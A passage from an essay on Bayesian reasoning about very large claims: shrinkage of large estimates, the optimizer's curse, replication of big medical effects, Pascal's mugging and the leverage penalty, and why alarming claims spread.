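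The crack should also change how large a flood she expects. Most floods are small, but if this dam bursts, the flood's size will depend on how much water is behind it and on the shape of the valley. Knowing how often small floods happen elsewhere would add almost nothing to her estimate.

Wars similarly become more predictable once they are under way. On Clauset's curve, the chance of a war reaching ten million deaths is about 2% when it has just passed 7,061 deaths and about 30% when it has already killed a million. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), Clauset, Walter and colleagues examined yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. They found that fighting was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier from one year to the next as to subside by the same factor, except that very large civil wars tended to subside. Large wars became large mainly because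 the fighting intensified, so generals and diplomats watching a war intensify have better evidence about its final size than the record of all wars provides.

Knowing the mechanism behind an event can also lower its prior probability. A magnitude 9 earthquake requires a fault to slip along hundreds of kilometres, so geologists can practically rule one out beneath England, regardless of the rate they would get by extrapolating the Gutenberg–Richter line from smaller earthquakes.

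All these cases involve an observation. A story about how a crack might form in a dam is much weaker evidence than an observed crack, because an engineer could invent one for almost any dam.

### Why large estimates tend to be too large

The sizes discussed so far have been measured fairly well. But the size of an effect is often only a rough estimate, and then there is good reason to doubt large estimates.

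Suppose an analyst estimates how much good a charity's programme does. Her estimate, x, is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose also that the true values of programmes like this one follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ, and that the errors follow one with a standard deviation of σ. (About two-thirds of the values on a bell curve lie within one standard deviation of its centre.) Bayes' rule then gives

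corrected estimate = x · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. The corrected estimate is an average of the prior's centre, here zero, and the original estimate, each weighted by one over the square of its standard deviation. If x = 10, τ = 1 and σ = 3, the corrected estimate is 10 × 1/(1 + 9) = 1. If σ were 0.5 it would be 8, and if σ were 10 it would be about 0.1.

When the analyst reports 10, the most likely explanation is a programme worth about 1 and an error of about 9. A programme worth 10 would be ten standard deviations above the average, which practically never happens. An error of 9 is three standard deviations, which is unusual but does happen. This is why the estimate drops from 10 to 1 even though she was as likely to guess too low as too high.

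That reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that effects follow a bell curve. Real effects may have a heavier tail, with very large values turning up much more often than under a bell curve. Suppose the error is still 3 and 99 programmes in 100 come from the same distribution as before, but one in 100 comes from a much wider one, with a standard deviation of 10.

| Estimate | Corrected, if all programmes come from the narrow curve | Corrected, if one in 100 comes from the wide curve |
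|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 2 | 18.3 |

With the heavier tail, an estimate of 20 needs hardly any correction, because an ordinary programme could produce it only through an error of about 18, or six standard deviations. It is much more likely that the analyst has found one of the rare exceptional programmes. If she sometimes misplaced a decimal point, however, a figure of 20 might be a slip. To correct a large estimate, we have to know how often large effects occur and how often people make large mistakes.

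### Choosing the largest estimate

Donors and investors usually compare many estimates and pick the highest, which makes the problem worse. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If several projects are all worth exactly zero, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest of three estimates will be about 0.85 on average. The highest of ten will be about 1.5, and the highest of a hundred about 2.5. None of the estimates is biased, but the highest is the one with the largest upward error.

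The optimizer's curse can arise even without formal calculations. Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) describes a donor who informally compares how good several funding opportunities feel, and points out that the donor is still choosing the best of several uncertain judgements.

Shrinking every estimate with an accurate prior removes the curse, but it may not change which option ranks first. If all the options share one bell-curve prior and all the errors are equally large, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though the donor should expect less from it. If some estimates are much rougher than others, the ranking can change.

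Holden Karnofsky emphasized this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He argued against donors multiplying several guesses together and giving to whichever charity has the highest result. He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, then 3.66. By that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

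Karnofsky then applies shrinkage to a much stranger case. Someone demands money and threatens to harm an enormous number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. Karnofsky sets the spread of true values at 1, and supposes that the claimed value X is so rough that its error is also X. Putting those figures into the formula gives

corrected value = X / (X² + 1).

A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so in this case bigger claims deserve less weight. But this happens only because the error grows with the claim while the prior keeps its thin tail. If the error stayed the same size, the corrected value would rise with the claim. It would also rise if true values followed a power law like the one for war deaths, roughly threefold for every tenfold increase in the claim, even with errors as large as Karnofsky supposes. Other writers respond to such threats with a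 leverage penalty, which is a prior that falls in proportion to the number of people affected. This penalty needs a separate defence.

Karnofsky admits that choosing the prior is hard. BeerAdvocate had no formal reason for using ten imaginary reviews, and when it changed that number, its rankings changed dramatically. Nobody knows whether the prior for a deworming charity should be based on the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charitable donation. He also says he trusts his intuitions about these cases more than his framework. His argument is strongest against giving a badly supported number the same weight as a well-supported one.

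### Very large effects in medicine

Medicine offers a test, because researchers often repeat trials that had striking results. For *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (2012), Tiago Pereira, Ralph Horwitz and John Ioannidis searched the Cochrane database, a large collection of reviews of medical trials. They called an effect very large if it was statistically significant and had an odds ratio of at least 5, meaning the treatment changed the odds of some outcome at least fivefold. They also drew random samples of 250 topics for closer study.

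A study whose abstract is reproduced in PainScience's *Robust treatment effects are rare* examined 85,002 comparisons from 3,082 reviews. In 8,239 (9.7%), the first published trial had found a very large effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Striking study results, little reliability* (2012) reported that at least 90% of these effects became smaller once the researchers included later trials. For comparisons whose first trial found a very large effect, the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. Most of the very large effects came from small trials, typically with fewer than 100 patients and fewer than 20 medical events.

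If very large estimates were as likely to be too low as too high, about half of them would have grown. But an odds ratio of 4.20 is still a big effect, so a doctor who dismissed all these treatments would also have been wrong. Most of the large benefits that held up in repeated trials did not concern survival. StatsChat's *Use this new treatment while it still works* (2012) gives the example of alarms that help children stop wetting the bed.

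In 2016 Myura Nagendran and colleagues ran a stricter test on the same database. They looked for small trials with very large effects that had been followed by a trial with at least 200 medical events, and found only 44. Physician's Weekly reported that in 43 of these cases, the later trial's result was closer to no effect. The 44 may not be typical, since researchers have more reason to pay for a large trial when they doubt the earlier result.

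Trials of COVID-19 treatments show a smaller gap. In *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes*, odds ratios from small trials were about 15% more favourable than those from large trials, or 19% when the small trials had come out before the first large one. A smaller gap is to be expected, because the comparison covers small trials in general, not only those with striking results.

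### Are the top extinction estimates 50,000 times too high?

In June 2026 a blogger called titotal applied the optimizer's curse to estimates of existential risk, the risk that humanity will be destroyed. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulated a researcher who assesses 100 possible threats and ranks them. The simulation has three steps:

1. Draw each threat's true probability from a power law with α = 2, starting at 1 in 10 million. Threats ten times as likely to destroy humanity are then ten times rarer.
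2. Multiply each true probability by a random error. About two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, in either direction.
3. Pick the threat with the highest estimate and compare that estimate with the truth.

Across thousands of runs, the top threat typically appeared to have about a 1% chance of destroying humanity, when its true chance was about one in a million. The median overestimate was 60,000-fold.

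Most of that figure comes from the assumed errors. The largest of 100 random errors is usually about 2.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation here is a factor of 100, so the largest error is a factor of about 100,000. By contrast, 90% of the true probabilities lie within a single factor of ten. Under these assumptions the estimates contain almost no information, so almost any threat could rank first.

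One reader, dan.pandori, objected that the true threats were too similar and the errors too large. titotal replied with a run that had smaller errors and true probabilities covering seven orders of magnitude, and the median overestimate was still a factor of more than 100. Other settings change the result much more. The overestimate is a factor of about 1,000 with ten threats instead of 100, and it disappears with the most favourable combination titotal tried. titotal regards the power law as the weakest part of the model, because there is no record of human extinctions to check it against.

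titotal based the size of the errors on how widely experts disagree. An average of many forecasts should be more accurate than a single one if the forecasters make independent mistakes. titotal thinks many of them share the same mistakes, having learned from one another. Another reader, Jack_S, answered that several people had identified the danger from AI separately, often before anybody ranked it against other threats, and that later evidence should change the estimates. The model leaves out evidence of that kind. It also nearly rules out serious threats from the beginning, since there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 has a true probability of 1% or more.

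Reading the result as "50,000 times too high" also greatly overstates the error, because titotal reports a median, while a person's credence should be an average over the possibilities. For example, someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two tails should have a credence of 25% in heads. Under the model's assumptions, a threat estimated at 1% has a median true probability of about 1 in 3 million. Its average true probability is about 1 in 85,000, because a few of the threats with that estimate really are dangerous. The original estimate is then about 850 times too high, which is still an enormous error.

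The simulation is better evidence against comparing rough estimates with solid ones. In another version, titotal made half the threats "speculative", with typical errors of a factor of 100, and half "grounded", with typical errors of a factor of ten. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. This result assumes that both kinds of threat have the same spread of true probabilities. A reader, Jim Buhler, questioned whether we know enough to choose a common prior for such different problems. If speculative threats are more dangerous on average, part of the gap between the estimates is real.

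### Correcting a number and doubting a claim

An estimate can be far too large even though the effect is real, so a reason to doubt the size of an effect is not necessarily a reason to doubt that it exists. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* examined early studies linking various factors to psychiatric, neurological and other diseases. In 256 cases, the first study found a link and a later pooled analysis confirmed it. In 59% of those cases, the first study had overstated the link by more than half.

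A large effect also needs little correction if the measurement is good. The fall in deaths after Semmelweis made his doctors wash their hands was equivalent to an odds ratio of about 8, well above the threshold Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis used for a very large effect. But he counted deaths among thousands of women, while the trials in their study often had fewer than 100 patients. Chance alone could hardly have produced so large a fall, although that didn't settle whether handwashing caused it. The number of hospitals that would have to change their routines doesn't affect how much the estimate should be corrected.

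Shrinkage raises very low estimates as well as lowering high ones. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman learned that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Other rockets had failed far more often than the managers' figure implied, so adjusting their estimate towards that record would have raised it. The programme ended in 2011, having lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

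## Priors that fall as the claimed stakes rise

Records of past floods and wars can justify a lower prior for a large event, but only to the extent that they show large events are rarer. Some writers want a prior that falls much faster, in exact proportion to the number of people whose lives supposedly depend on you. They proposed this in response to a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging.

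### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But suppose you choose by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Then even a minute chance that he is telling the truth outweighs five dollars, provided he names a large enough number.

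The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retells the story as a dialogue between a mugger and the mathematician Blaise Pascal. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, the mugger will bring him 100 livres the next day. Pascal thinks there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the money. The mugger then raises the offer to 20,000 livres, and Pascal still refuses, because he thinks a stranger is much less likely to hand over 20,000 livres than 100.

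Pascal has reasoned well so far. Then the mugger claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The mugger makes his offer only after hearing this estimate. He promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days and he would give up only one, so he hands over the wallet.

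Pascal's mistake was to assign the same probability to promises of every size. A mugger who knows that probability can always promise enough to outweigh it. If Pascal's credence had kept falling as the promise grew, as it did when the mugger was offering livres, the mugger would have gained nothing by raising his offer. But we need a reason for it to fall fast enough, independent of our wish to avoid paying the mugger.

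Ordinary suspicion is part of the reason priors fall as the claimed stakes rise. One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that somebody who really had such powers would do well to exaggerate them tenfold and ask for ten dollars, so the number he names is poor evidence of what he can do. But this suspicion soon stops increasing much as the number grows, because a liar who says 10^18 could as easily have said 10^36. The larger number is therefore not a billion billion times harder to believe.

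Other readers thought the possibilities cancel out, since the mugger might just as well kill all those people because you paid. They cancel only if they are exactly equally likely, and people are at least slightly more likely to do what they say they will do than to do the opposite. With so many lives at stake, even the slightest difference in probability is enough to favor paying.

### Enormous numbers with short descriptions

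Bayesians often give simpler hypotheses higher priors, a practice known as Occam's razor. One way to make it precise is to write each hypothesis as a computer program and measure the shortest such program in bits (zeros and ones). A hypothesis that needs k bits then gets a prior proportional to

2^(−k),

so 20 extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable.

A program describing the mugger's magic powers from outside the Matrix would have to be long, because it would have to cover the physics of his home universe and his reasons for standing in an alley asking for five dollars. In a later essay, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky accepts this complexity as a sufficient answer if the mugger promises to save only a googol lives (10^100). A 332-bit description already has a prior of about 1 in 10^100, and the true description could easily be longer.

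Now suppose the mugger promises to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 raised to the power of a googol. For the prior to offset that payoff, the description would have to be more than a googol bits long, which is far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). But the description grows by only a few words, "ten to the power of a googol". If those words add ten bits, the prior falls by a factor of about a thousand, while the payoff grows by a factor with about a googol digits.

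Mathematicians can describe much larger numbers even more briefly. In the computer scientist Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, 3↑3 is 3^3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and each further arrow adds only one symbol. The stranger in Yudkowsky's original story threatened to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The difficulty remains even if nobody ever meets such a mugger. Any action has some tiny chance of affecting 3↑↑↑3 people, a tinier chance of affecting 3↑↑↑↑3, and so on. Because the payoffs grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the sum of the probability-weighted payoffs doesn't converge, and expected value can't be used to choose between actions. Yudkowsky thinks the stakes in Bostrom's story are too small to show this. He would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10^18, so he thinks Pascal's mistake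 is just that he gives the mugger's claim too high a probability.

### The leverage penalty

Robin Hanson suggested a reason for the prior to fall with the number of people at stake, which comes from counting. On a flight with 300 people aboard and a single pilot, only one person in 300 has everybody's life in their hands. More generally, suppose that T people ever live and that M of them each control the fate of N people. Suppose also that no one's fate depends on more than k controllers. We can count the pairs made up of a controller and a person they control. There are M × N of them, and since each person belongs to at most k such pairs, there can be no more than k × T. So

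M × N ≤ k × T, and therefore M / T ≤ k / N.

If you know nothing yet about which of the T people you are, your prior for controlling N fates should be at most k/N. Yudkowsky named this the leverage penalty. He sets k at 100, allowing for ten decisions that settle a person's fate and ten people responsible for each. Setting k to 1 keeps the numbers simple and doesn't change the argument.

Suppose that the mugger now produces evidence with a likelihood ratio of L. By the odds rule, a prior of 1/N becomes a credence of L / (L + N − 1). If N is much larger than L, this is close to L/N, so the expected number of lives saved by paying is about

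N × (L / N) = L.

The N cancels. In the table below, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of one million.

| Lives the mugger says you can save | Prior | Credence after the evidence | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 999 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 50% | 500,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 999,000 |
| 10^100 | 1 in 10^100 | 1 in 10^94 | 1 million |

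Once the claimed number is well above a million, the mugger gains nothing by raising it further. He can make the offer more attractive only by producing better evidence.

Without any evidence, the offer is worth one life on this calculation, which would still justify paying five dollars. Yudkowsky imagines someone accepting this and bargaining the mugger down to a penny for a 500th of the lives. He therefore combines the leverage penalty with the penalty for long descriptions. If the prior probability that anyone has such magical powers is one in a trillion, evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million makes the offer worth only a millionth of a life. Combining the penalties should also make the total expected value finite. With the leverage penalty alone, each possible number of people would add about one life to the sum, so the sum would grow without limit.

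### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky then raises an objection to the penalty he has just defended. In his example, the mugger opens a gap in the sky, edged with blue fire, while people in nearby streets scream. You still don't believe he can save a googolplex of people, because your prior was one in a googolplex and no experience could provide enough evidence to overcome it. Even the chance of all your neurons misfiring and producing the same experience by accident is greater than that. Yudkowsky calls someone who reasons this way Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

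A few days later a colleague at your physics institute shows you some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. You notice that if the equations are right, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. Those people would never exist if we destroyed ourselves first, so everyone alive today would have impossibly great influence. So you tell your colleague that her equations must be wrong.

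The cancellation shown above partly answers the objection about the mugger. If the blue fire has a likelihood ratio of a billion, the expected value of paying is about a billion lives, so you would hand over the five dollars while remaining practically certain that the money will do no good. Yudkowsky finds this odd, but less stupid than ignoring the fire.

Yudkowsky's own response would be to reconsider the prior. Suppose you gave a claim a prior of 10^−100 and then met evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 10^10. The odds rule gives a posterior of about 10^−90. But people whose priors are any good should almost never find themselves in that position, so you probably set the prior wrong. Yudkowsky insists that you must actually see such evidence before revising the prior, not just imagine it.

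This is sensible advice, but it creates a difficulty. Suppose you think there is a one in a million chance that the argument for the leverage penalty is flawed, and that if so, the mugger's claim should have a prior of one in a billion. Then your overall prior is at least 1 in 10^15, even before you see any blue fire. That is far higher than one in a googolplex, and multiplying it by a googolplex of lives brings back the original problem. Yudkowsky's mugger makes a similar argument, and Yudkowsky replies that he is willing to be inconsistent here, because no finite mind can work out everything its beliefs imply.

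Yudkowsky thinks ordinary evidence is enough when the numbers at stake fit inside the known universe. He supposes, very roughly, that the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life, while about 10^11 people have lived on Earth, for up to a century each. The prior of being one of these early people is then about 1 in 10^69. But almost nobody in that whole history would have experiences like yours. If only early humans have them, your experiences are strong enough evidence to overcome that prior and conclude that you are one of those humans.

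That reply compares early people with later people in the same long history. It doesn't address the physicist's equations, which bear on whether history will be long at all. If humanity dies out next century, everyone will have lived on a planet like ours, so living here is no evidence for a long history over a short one. But if you treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, living here is strong evidence for a short history, because people like you would be a tiny fraction of a long one. Philosophers call this the doomsday argument. Others reply that a history containing more people was more likely to include you, which exactly cancels the effect. Anyone who uses the leverage penalty against a theory of the universe has to take a side in this unsettled dispute.

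### Bystanders, paperclips and one very unhappy person

Suppose a woman waiting for a bus overhears the mugger's offer to you. He hasn't asked her for anything, so she seems to have no leverage and no penalty. She could then believe him while you could not. But if she reached for her purse to pay on your behalf, she too would have to stop believing him, even though she would have learned nothing new about him.

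The solution is to apply the penalty to the situation instead of the choice. Very few people ever wait for a bus next to somebody who can save N lives, just as very few people are made such an offer. The bystander should therefore start with about the same prior as you. Similarly, suppose a million people hold lottery tickets, the organisers phone the one winner, and pranksters phone ten of the losers. Someone who answers a call has a 1 in 11 chance of having won. A flatmate who overhears it should assign the same probability, although she has no ticket and nothing to gain.

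The penalty is harder to defend when the stakes aren't people. Suppose the mugger offers a googolplex of paperclips to a collector who cares only about paperclips. The counting argument relied on not knowing which of the T people you were. The collector knows she isn't a paperclip, so the number of paperclips is no evidence of how rare her position is. Yudkowsky suggests counting causes instead of people, because in any finite network of causes and effects, an event chosen at random is unlikely to be one on which N others depend. This may cover paperclips, but the collector then has to regard herself as an event chosen at random, which is harder to justify than regarding herself as a person chosen at random.

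In *Tactics against antipascal mugging*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant points out that the mugger could threaten a single person with enormously intense suffering. Hanson's argument depends on the number of people affected, so it doesn't apply to this threat. It answers the version about saving many people, but not the general problem of payoffs that grow faster than probabilities shrink.

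### The world and your place in it

Suppose a geologist says a volcano is about to erupt and threatens a million people. That is a claim about the world, and the counting argument gives no reason to doubt it. But if one of the million says that everyone's survival depends on her, she is making a claim about her own influence, and only a few of them could be right. If we know nothing about her, we should start with a very low prior. If she is the governor, whose order would start the evacuation, ordinary evidence of her position, such as the nameplate on her office door, is enough to overcome that prior.

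The leverage penalty therefore supports the size heuristic much less often than it first seems to. It applies when a claim implies that somebody holds a rare position, and ordinary evidence about that position can overcome it. We should be more suspicious of a letter telling us that we alone can save the city than of a warning sent to all its residents. But a claim about the world sometimes implies a claim about our own influence, as the physicist's equations did, and this matters in the debate about whether the present century is unusually important.

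### The most influential century

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill argued that we are unlikely to live at the most influential time in history. A time's influence, in his sense, is roughly how much good people can do by using their resources then instead of saving them for later. If later generations will have better opportunities to do good, it may be wiser for donors to invest their money and let those generations spend it.

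MacAskill began with a prior that treats every century alike. Under this prior, if humanity lasts for a million centuries, ours has a one in a million chance of being the most influential. He thought the arguments that our century is special were not strong enough to overcome this prior. He also argued that people have become better at shaping the future as they have learned more, which is a reason to expect later centuries to be more influential.

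Toby Ord, another philosopher, replied that MacAskill had chosen the wrong prior, because it matters that early centuries come first. If a family hopes to pass a vase down through a thousand generations, whoever breaks it takes it from all the generations that follow, and nobody can break it again. The second generation's care therefore matters more than the nine-hundredth's, even if every generation is equally clumsy. Extinction likewise can happen only once, and it would deprive humanity of everything that might have come later.

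Ord preferred priors that give earlier periods more weight, such as those behind Laplace's rule of succession. According to that rule, something that has not happened in n trials has a 1 in n + 2 chance of happening in the next one. Our species is about 3,000 centuries old, so an event that would permanently settle its future has a prior of about 1 in 3,000 for the next century. If we count from the beginning of farming, about 120 centuries ago, the prior is about 1 in 120. To reach a credence of 50%, we would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million on MacAskill's prior, but only about 3,000 or 120 on these two.

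Ord is right that we should take our early position into account when choosing the prior, since we know about it and it affects how much influence we might have. His prior fits influence over extinction well, but it fits less well if the best opportunities come from knowledge that later people will have and we lack. We can't choose the prior from the length of the future alone, just as the dam engineers couldn't choose a reference class from the records alone.

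A century can also be dangerous without being the most influential. If the risk of extinction were 10% in every century, ours would not be unusually dangerous, but humanity would have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving another hundred centuries. Anyone who expects both a 10% risk now and a very long future must therefore think that the risk will fall, which makes the present unusual. A low prior on living at an unusual time is a reason to doubt that both expectations are right, but it doesn't determine whether we should expect less danger now or a shorter future.

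### Charities that might save everyone

Donors face a similar question when a charity says it can lower the risk of human extinction. Karnofsky argued that donors should shrink high, uncertain estimates of a charity's value towards what charities usually achieve. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that such estimates need correcting, but argues that only an extreme prior would lower them enough to make these charities a bad choice.

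The post's clearest example is the search for asteroids. An asteroid the size of the one linked to the death of the dinosaurs strikes about once in 100 million years, so the chance of a strike in any century is about one in a million. For roughly $100 million, astronomers ruled out a collision of that size in the near future. The post treats this as removing a one-in-a-million chance that ten billion people would die, which is equivalent to saving 10,000 lives at $10,000 each, along with one millionth of humanity's future. International aid saves a life for about $1,000, by the post's estimate, so aid does better if we count only people alive today. The asteroid search matches aid if humanity's entire future is worth ten times as much as everyone now living.

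Now suppose that someone values the future a million times as much as everyone alive today. She would prefer the asteroid search unless she gave the estimate less than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. The post asks where such an extreme doubt could come from. According to Carl Shulman, whom it quotes, vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charities that try to save lives in rich ones. A bell-curve prior for charities would have practically ruled that out. Shulman also shows where such a prior leads:

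1. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, some past efforts, such as asteroid tracking, were immensely valuable for their cost.
2. According to the prior, no charity can be immensely valuable for its cost.
3. So humanity will almost certainly die out early, stagnate or have a very limited future.

It would be strange to learn humanity's fate from the performance of ordinary charities. The reasoning fails in the same way as the Muggle's rejection of the physics equations.

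The post also uses a less extreme prior, a power law for the number of lives a charity can save with a million dollars. Under this prior, one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Charities in the second group do a hundred times as much good but are a thousand times rarer, so a donor needs only about ten times as much evidence for one of them to be an equally good bet. Most of the million charities are easy to rule out, since no one expects a donkey sanctuary, for example, to save 100,000 people. If the second group were only a hundred times rarer, its greater effect would exactly offset its rarity, as it does under the leverage penalty.

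This is a good argument against dismissing a charity merely because it claims to do so much, but a much weaker argument for any particular charity. The asteroid estimate rests on a known rate of impacts and on telescopes that can find the asteroids. The post takes another estimate from a conference talk, that research on AI risk saves eight lives per dollar, and this estimate has no such support. The post's calculation also assumes that a project either achieves what its supporters estimate or achieves nothing. It leaves out harmful projects, and a small chance of great harm can outweigh a similar chance of great good.

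### Bounded values and ignored chances

We could also keep our credences the same and change how we make decisions. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that every way of doing this has a serious drawback.

They imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he keeps offering new exchanges. Each one multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 exchanges, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

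Any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory favours giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough payoff. A timid theory at some point lets you turn down any increase in the payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny loss of probability. On a non-transitive theory, each prospect in a series can be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas largely set aside non-transitivity, which other philosophers have discussed at length. People with non-transitive preferences may pay for a series of exchanges that ends with the prospect they started with.

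The leverage penalty can't help here, because the devil's story fixes the probabilities. If the penalty is right, we will seldom meet such offers in real life, but we would still need to decide what to do if we met one.

One timid solution is to limit how valuable outcomes can be. Suppose you count no rescue as worth more than saving a billion people. At Pascal's odds of one in 10 quadrillion, the mugger's offer is worth at most a ten-millionth of a life, whatever number he names. But you would then also prefer saving a billion people for certain to a 99.9% chance of saving all eight billion. And if the limit applies to everything good in the universe, happy civilisations in other galaxies might already have brought the total close to it, leaving little reason to save our own. A limit on how bad things can be is even harder to accept. It implies that another year of misery can become less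 bad because many people have already suffered, which Beckstead and Thomas doubt.

Reckless theories avoid these results but lead to other problems. Choosing by expected value is reckless if there is no upper limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness conflicts with plausible principles about preferring options that are better in some cases and worse in none. It also makes people prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any certain finite good.

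Another timid solution is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. This disposes of the mugger but also rules out many useful precautions. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of building collapses, which may affect one structure in a million each year, or fewer. They are this rare because designers, builders and inspectors work to prevent them. If every inspector treated a one in a million risk as zero and stopped checking, collapses would become much more common. We could apply the threshold to the whole inspection system rather than each building, but then we need a rule for grouping risks. Otherwise, someone could ignore each of a million lottery tickets in turn and conclude that nobody will win.

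A better reason for ignoring some tiny probabilities is that we can't estimate them accurately. Pascal had no way to tell a chance of one in 10^16 from one in 10^20, yet his decision depended on the difference. Unlike a fixed threshold, this reason doesn't apply when we know the probability exactly, such as the 1 in 2^50 chance of getting fifty heads in a row from a fair coin.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of the mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub asks you to buy him a pint, and argues from plausible claims about the long-term future that even everyday actions have a minute chance of affecting what happens to humanity. The leverage penalty helps less here because, on Yudkowsky's account, we have good evidence that we live early enough to matter. You could still ask whether buying the pint is any more likely to help humanity than keeping your money.

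The leverage penalty and the choice between MacAskill's and Ord's priors affect how likely we should think a claim is, so they concern evidence. A limit on value and a willingness to accept long odds concern what we care about. Two people could agree on every probability in Bostrom's dialogue and still disagree about handing over the wallet, because one of them cares less about each extra day of happiness after the first trillion. If she tells the mugger that he hasn't given her enough evidence, she is giving him the wrong reason, because she would keep her wallet even if he proved that the chance was exactly one in 10 quadrillion.

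## Claims that spread because they are alarming

Pascal's mugger named an enormous number because it might persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet. Ordinary claims can also reach us because somebody gains by repeating them, or because they are exciting to repeat. This process, selection for spreading, supports the size heuristic regardless of how rare large events are. If alarming falsehoods spread more easily than alarming truths, an alarming claim that has reached you is less likely to be true than it would otherwise seem.

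### The exchange on LessWrong

The 2025 exchange on LessWrong was about this defence. leogao advised going by "bigness of claim" in reaction to a kind of argument about AI seen in a tweet. People who call a 95% credence in doom overconfident often see nothing wrong with 5%, and the argument is that 5% is just as extreme because it means being 95% confident of survival. Which of the two is the big claim then depends on the reference class. Someone who chooses all occasions on which something more intelligent has emerged can say that survival would be the surprise.

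leogao thought that this rarely persuades anyone who doesn't already agree, and that the people it fails to persuade are behaving sensibly. Checking a claim in detail is expensive, and large claims often come from cranks and scammers. Listeners therefore ask first whether the speaker is trying to fool them, and a clever point about reference classes only makes them warier. The speaker should begin with costly signals, which are signs of honesty that a fraudster would struggle to produce. The detailed evidence can wait until the listener has a reason to look at it.

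The main reply came from a participant who accepted this as advice about persuasion but rejected it as advice about belief. The replier argued that a claim's large implications are a reason for scepticism only when you suspect that the claim may have been shaped by what spreads well. Otherwise, a claim that something terrible will happen is no less likely to be true than other claims. The replier agreed that some people, in some situations, are right to assume they are listening to a crank, but thought leogao's general rule was wrong for people who had already studied the arguments about AI.

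A third participant agreed with leogao that small things happen more often than large ones, and added that people usually have better evidence for their small claims than for their big ones. They also thought that almost every belief has faced some pressure to spread, so we should ask how much pressure there was, not whether there was any. The replier answered that most possible arrangements of the universe contain no life, so one could equally argue that something very big and very bad is likely. Neither argument seemed precise enough to use. Big claims are also more worth checking.

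Historical records can show how often large events such as floods and wars happen. People probably do have weaker evidence for claims about such events. Someone who tells you that it rained this morning has usually looked out of the window, while someone who tells you that the currency will collapse by Christmas has seen nothing comparable, so the second person's word should change your beliefs less. But weak evidence only limits how far a claim's probability rises above its prior. The probability should fall below the prior only if you are more likely to hear the claim when it is false than when it is true.

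### When repetition counts against a claim

Suppose that people make 1,000 large claims in a year, of which 10 are true and 990 are false, and that you hear only the ones that other people repeat. The odds rule then gives

odds that a claim you hear is true = prior odds × (share of true claims repeated / share of false claims repeated).

Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are true. If people repeat half of the true claims and 5% of the false ones, you hear 5 true claims and about 50 false ones, so about 9% of what you hear is true. If they repeat half of the false ones as well, you hear 495 false claims, and the share that is true falls to 1%.

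| How people choose what to repeat | True claims repeated | False claims repeated | Share of the claims you hear that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| They check first | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| They check first, but find the subject dull | 5% | 0.5% | 9% |
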